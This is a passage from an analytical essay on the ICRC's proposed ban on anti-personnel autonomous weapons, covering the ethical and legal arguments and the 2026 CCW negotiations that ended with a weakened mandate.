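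An obvious objection is that killing someone with a shell respects their dignity no more than killing them with an autonomous weapon. An artillery crew may kill soldiers it has never seen and knows nothing about. The ICRC could reply that the crew has chosen to attack a particular place at a particular time, while the user of an autonomous weapon has only approved a type of target. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, since the user has also deliberated before activating the weapon. The argument from dignity therefore depends on how specific that deliberation must be, and neither Davison nor the ICRC gives a clear answer.

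The argument from restraint has the same weakness over a few seconds, because nobody can call back a shell either. It is stronger over longer periods. A shell lands soon after someone decides to fire it, but an autonomous weapon may search for hours, and in that time a person looking at the target could have changed their mind.

Some defenders of a ban are more concerned about who the victims will be. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian practitioner, argued in *The machines must not choose who dies*, on the ICRC's blog, that the people who suffer most from automated weapons will be those least able to make them or defend themselves against them. Owuamanam wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest.

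### Surrender, wounds and the legal case

The legal argument is easier to test against particular cases. A person's protection depends on conduct and intention, and it can change within seconds. The user of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would have to judge at activation whether unknown people will be lawful targets at an unknown later moment. The ICRC gives several examples of why a target profile cannot do this for them:

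- A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands to surrender may look, to a sensor, like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire.
- Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to seek medical care.
- A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps protection from attack. One who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so. Both carry out the same actions.
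- Even a white flag is ambiguous. Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States see a wish to negotiate.

The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A commander who sends a swarm that cannot recognise clear signs of surrender or injury may break this rule, because the commander can expect it to strike many people who are already out of the fight. The reported killing of soldiers by Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar would raise this question if it happened.

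Most enemy soldiers are lawful targets, even when they are asleep or retreating. In a trench with no civilians nearby, a weapon that attacks everyone might hit mostly lawful targets. But some people there may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon offers no way to spare them. Human soldiers also miss or ignore surrenders, but they can be trained to look for them and punished for ignoring them.

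The legal argument shows that anti-personnel autonomous weapons are very hard to use lawfully. But some uses could still be lawful, and engineers could someday build a weapon that recognises surrender well enough. Justifying a complete ban therefore also requires the ethical argument, or the practical argument that a clear rule is easier to enforce than a list of exceptions.

### Guarded perimeters and crewed tanks

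Defending a fenced perimeter looks like the best candidate for an exception. An army could put up warning signs, declare that anyone who enters is hostile, and let a sentry gun fire by itself. The ICRC observed in 2021 that using autonomous weapons to deny an area has much the same military rationale as laying a minefield. But people who cross a fence may be refugees, children or deserters, and an army can also defend the perimeter by having a person decide when to fire. To the ICRC's knowledge in 2021, sentry guns could select human targets autonomously, but users still had to authorise each use of force. Commercial developers had offered versions without that step. An exception would save staff and let the gun keep working if its communications link failed, but these advantages are modest compared with the risk.

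The ICRC also cites earlier treaties that protect people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. According to the ICRC, such bans have not held back similar technology for use against objects. Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent because states banned them for their indiscriminate effects. Blinding lasers and exploding bullets are less close because states objected to the injuries they cause, and an autonomous weapon can kill with an ordinary bullet. The ICRC acknowledges, however, that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

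The crewed tank is a harder problem for the ethical argument. The proposed ban would allow an autonomous munition to strike a tank, even though the crew would be killed by algorithm as much as infantry would. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues noted in 2020 that ethical concerns could also arise with inhabited military targets. The ICRC's distinction makes better sense legally, because a tank remains a military objective by nature, while the status of a person on foot can change at any moment.

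The ICRC drew that line more exactly in August 2026, when its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ban would depend on what triggers the weapon rather than on who dies. Engineers and reviewers can check the trigger, but this test does not resolve the moral problem of the crew.

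### Police forces, armed groups and criminals

The working paper covers police use and proliferation, which the 2025–26 position paper left aside. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. In war a soldier may be a lawful target simply for being an enemy soldier, but police may not target anyone for their status alone. A weapon that fires at anything shaped like a person cannot establish that force is necessary, so the ICRC considers its use in law enforcement likely to be incompatible with human rights law. This objection is stronger than the one about war because it applies even if the weapon identifies everyone correctly.

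The ICRC also fears that armed groups, criminals and terrorists will acquire or modify these weapons. On its website, it describes them as relatively cheap and easy to develop. That makes proliferation a serious danger, but it also limits what a treaty can do about it. A ban could stop states from producing anti-personnel models and selling them abroad, but it would do much less to stop a group that assembles one from a commercial drone and a small computer.

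The working paper asked states to add the anti-personnel ban to the GGE's draft. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW review conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for states to revisit the ban urgently.

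## Have states accepted that new rules are needed?

A majority of the CCW's 128 parties want to negotiate new rules on autonomous weapons. Russia sees no need for them, and the United States prefers to work out how existing law applies. Because the parties decide by consensus, either country can hold up the rest.

### The case for existing law

Russia set out its view in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference in November. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate argued that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for extra bans or restrictions. The delegate also thought that such weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm. Russia accepts that compliance with the law depends on human control, but wants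 each state to decide what form that control takes.

The American delegate was less blunt, but did not ask for any new prohibition. The United States welcomed the GGE's agreement on what these weapons are and on why lawful use requires control and human judgement. It wanted the next round of talks to clarify how existing rules apply and which measures would help states follow them. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice, because the technology and its military uses are changing quickly.

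Türkiye made a similar argument in more legal detail at the GGE's last session, according to a separate United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the words "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Türkiye also opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

A serious argument supports these positions. If users cannot direct a weapon at a lawful target or limit its effects, the law already forbids the attack. A new ban would either repeat existing law or prohibit some attacks that are lawful now. General rules also survive changes in technology better than detailed ones. India warned against stigmatising new technology and obstructing legitimate research. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, said that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would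 hardly be effective.

### The ICRC's reply

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, answered part of this argument in a joint call in October 2023. They said that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. They wanted new rules to clarify and strengthen the law.

Türkiye's statement is good evidence for their point. Türkiye said that wherever the GGE's text uses "must", the word binds each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the most detailed rules on attacks. Two armies could therefore use the same weapon, both say they are obeying existing law, and accept different duties. A new treaty would reduce this problem only among the states that joined it.

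The ICRC also replies that some of its concerns go beyond existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, it called for prohibitions "additional and complementary to existing IHL" to address ethical as well as legal and humanitarian concerns. The ICRC would object to a machine process that selects people to kill even if the weapon struck only lawful targets.

These replies support different conclusions. Disagreement about the general rules is a reason to clarify them. The United States says it wants this too, and a non-binding document could provide some of the clarification. The ethical objection does support a new prohibition, but it will not persuade a government that sees no moral difference between an autonomous weapon and an artillery shell.

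### Davison's part in the talks

Davison's own words at CCW meetings are hard to identify because the ICRC publishes its statements in the organisation's name. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the ICRC's speaker on 2 December 2021 only as "Mr." The ICRC's 2024 statement to the GGE, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks*, which repeated the call for two bans, is also in the organisation's name.

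The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) names Davison as rapporteur of a workshop held outside the CCW on 3 February 2022. The workshop was meant to help the Movement, which consists of the ICRC, the national societies and their federation, agree on a common position. A rapporteur summarises what other people say, so this record doesn't show Davison's own opinion. By October 2026 another official, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms unit, had delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026).

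### From a joint call to a rolling text

Many governments had already moved towards a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts all others, as the ICRC proposed in 2021. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022. In May 2023 the GGE set out its own structure of prohibitions and limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) said that this structure could form the basis of new rules, but was not binding and needed more specific and practical content.

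Guterres and Spoljaric added a deadline in their joint call in October 2023, asking governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, as UN News reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The CCW's parties were more cautious in November. They told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report by the end of 2026. This allowed states to discuss the contents of a treaty without agreeing to have one.

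Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, introduced the rolling text at its second session in 2024. States worked through successive versions over two and a half years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW.

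Governments also discussed autonomous weapons at a conference Austria hosted in Vienna on 29–30 April 2024, which ended with a summary by the Austrian chair rather than a negotiated agreement. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The REAIM summits cover military AI more broadly and have produced political declarations, which do not bind the governments that endorse them.

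The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. It adopted a second in December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, which led to consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a third by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. In the First Committee, 163 countries voted for another resolution on 29 October 2026, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

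Fewer states support a treaty than voted for these resolutions. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate, and a government can vote for further discussion while opposing binding rules. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one.

In March, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that Ambassador In den Bosch thought governments would realistically miss the 2026 deadline, and that some countries might then pursue a separate treaty. On 25 August, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. In a statement quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they said the concerns were the same "but the risks have intensified".

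### What the ICRC wanted from the final draft

The GGE's draft report of July 2026 turned the rolling text into numbered paragraphs. The ICRC's working paper listed the provisions that states had to keep and those they still had to add. The table compares the draft with the report the GGE adopted in September.

| Provision | July draft | ICRC's request | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons covered | Included | Keep | Included |
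| Ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Included | Keep | Not retained |
| Human judgement and control | Included, with specific measures | Keep in full | Principle kept, with less guidance |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Included | Keep | Removed |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Missing | Add | Missing |
| Limit to military objectives by nature | Missing | Restore | Apparently missing |

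The draft's ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects was narrower than the ICRC's 2021 proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. It applied only where users could not anticipate and limit the effects "as required by IHL", so it mostly restated the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC still valued it, because another paragraph required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceable means that investigators can reconstruct what a system did. Together, the two paragraphs would have given armed forces more specific requirements to check than the general rule.

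The draft went beyond the principle of human control and listed practical measures. It also called for tests in realistic and changing conditions. The ICRC wanted to keep this level of detail.

The ICRC thought that the absence of two provisions significantly weakened the draft. One was a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The other limited targets to military objectives by nature, and had appeared in earlier versions of the rolling text, including that of December 2025. The ICRC said this limit would prevent, for example, a strike on a civilian bus that had carried troops but had since returned to civilian use.

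Despite these gaps, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It evidently thought it was more likely to win the missing provisions once treaty negotiations began. The risk was that states would treat the draft as the most they had to accept.

### The report adopted in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September 2026, though officially it was still the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

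Human Rights Watch lists several losses besides those in the table. The report no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, although Davison regards development as the first stage at which people can exercise control. It leaves out ethical considerations, on which much of the case for an anti-personnel ban depends. It also refers only to IHL, not to international law in general, which leaves little room for the ICRC's concern about police use. Ireland regretted the loss of a requirement for new legal reviews after a weapon is modified. The United States said the group needed more time on that subject.

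Brazil said the report had failed even to recognise obligations that already follow from IHL, in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. This was the most awkward criticism for states that think existing law is enough, because if everyone agrees that this rule exists, no state should have much reason to oppose writing it down. Some states may have objected only to the wording, but then they disagree about what the rule means, as the ICRC has argued.

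In the report, states also agreed for the first time on a working description of these weapons, which both the United States and the ICRC welcomed. Before the adoption, in den Bosch explained how the chair understood the description. It depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If a commander picks out a particular enemy formation, a weapon sent against it may fall outside the description. If the commander specifies only a class of target and the weapon chooses among the objects in that class, the description covers it. On this reading, a munition that searches an area for tanks is an autonomous weapon, even though the United States has treated some munitions of that kind as semi-autonomous. The chair's explanation is not part of the description, however, and Türkiye said that the wording did not commit states to any future definition.

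The report also affirmed that control and human judgement are necessary and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, the ICRC's representative welcomed this but called the lack of operational guidance a "missed opportunity". The speaker used a dozen synonyms for "finished" to stress that the GGE had completed its mandate and should not get the same one again.

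The ICRC still thought that the report, together with the group's earlier work, gave states a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, although several provisions it had called essential in August were now missing. It therefore cared more about starting negotiations than about any particular text.

### The November review conference

States came to Geneva on 16 November with two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A protocol would be a binding addition to the CCW, like its existing rules on mines and blinding lasers.

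Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week:

- Earlier in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate".
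- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said that it would be a protocol.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said about closed meetings. Other reports confirm the main result, which is that the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the talks will continue for two more years, with 2028 as the target for a possible accord.

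Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive. It said that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument and called this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference, so the ministry had some interest in presenting it as a success.

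The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Three days later Spoljaric raised the issue in a statement to the UN Security Council. In its title for the published statement, the ICRC insisted that no weapon should put warfare beyond human control.

In 2021 the parties asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. That is progress, though it took five years. The loss of "negotiate" matters less than campaigners suggest. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention,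 and it could decide by vote. The CCW's negotiators have neither advantage, so Russia or the United States can still insist on a non-binding document or on none.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they were also willing to act without the major military powers. States could instead write a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined either of those. Some supporters of negotiations are reluctant to take that course. South Africa, for example, asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September but warned in the same speech against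 moving the talks outside the CCW.
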